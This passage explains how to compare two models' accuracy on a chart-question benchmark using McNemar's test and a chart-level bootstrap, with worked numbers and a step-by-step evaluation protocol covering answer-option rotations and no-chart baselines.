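A scores 80% and B scores 77%. The 435 questions on which both models did equally well say nothing about which is better. If the models were equally good, the other 65 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With $b$ questions that only A got right and $c$ that only B got right, and a correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers, the statistic is

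$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(|40 - 25| - 1)^2}{40 + 25} = \frac{196}{65} \approx 3.0$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. Two equally good models would produce a split this uneven about 8% of the time, so the three-point lead is suggestive but doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. A 95% interval for the lead runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a p-value of about 0.25 and waste much of the information.

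The same lead of 15 questions can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the models disagree:

| Only A right | Only B right | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 7.8 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 25 | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| 115 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.34 |

More questions help. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the counts are 80 and 50, and the p-value falls to about 0.01.

McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent, but chart questions often aren't. *FinChart-Bench* asks nearly six questions per chart, so a model that misreads one legend can lose several points. Piercy and colleagues had the same problem with questions about videos and used a bootstrap. They drew videos at random with replacement, kept all the questions on each video together, recalculated the difference in score and repeated this many times. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% confidence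 interval. On a chart benchmark, the tester should draw charts instead of videos.

Comparing many models can produce false positives. Ten equally good models make 45 pairs, and a 5% threshold would flag about two of those pairs as different. The test can also compare one model in two conditions, such as with and without the chart. It can't show why one score is higher, so it can't replace the other methods.

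### A protocol for a chart benchmark

The following plan assumes 500 four-option questions with known answers, all of which a person could answer with the options covered.

1. Have an expert set the acceptable range for every numeric answer before any model sees the questions.
2. Ask each question in free response with the chart, and record the answer. Then show the options and record the choice.
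3. Ask the question again in a fresh conversation, with the options visible from the start, in all four rotations. Use one prompt format, publish it, and accept any reply that clearly identifies an option.
4. Ask the multiple-choice version without the chart, and then with the options alone.
5. Replace one option at random with "none of the above" and ask once more with the chart. Choosing it every time then scores only 25%.
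6. Redraw a sample of the charts with new data and repeat the free-response question.

Steps 2 to 5 require nine answers per question, or 4,500 per model. Testing two or three other prompt formats on 100 questions would show whether formatting matters for these models.

The main result should be free-response accuracy, with a 95% interval for the difference between each pair of models, calculated by resampling charts. Next to it, the report should give multiple-choice accuracy averaged over the rotations, the share of questions answered correctly in every rotation, and accuracy without the chart and from the options alone, compared with the 25% chance level. For questions that include "none of the above", it should give accuracy separately for those where that option was correct and those where it was wrong. It should also give the change in accuracy on redrawn charts and the number of replies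 the grader couldn't interpret.

If a study can run only two conditions, the best pair is probably free response with the chart and free response without it. Neither gives the model answer options that could help it, and the difference between the two scores measures how much the model needed the chart.
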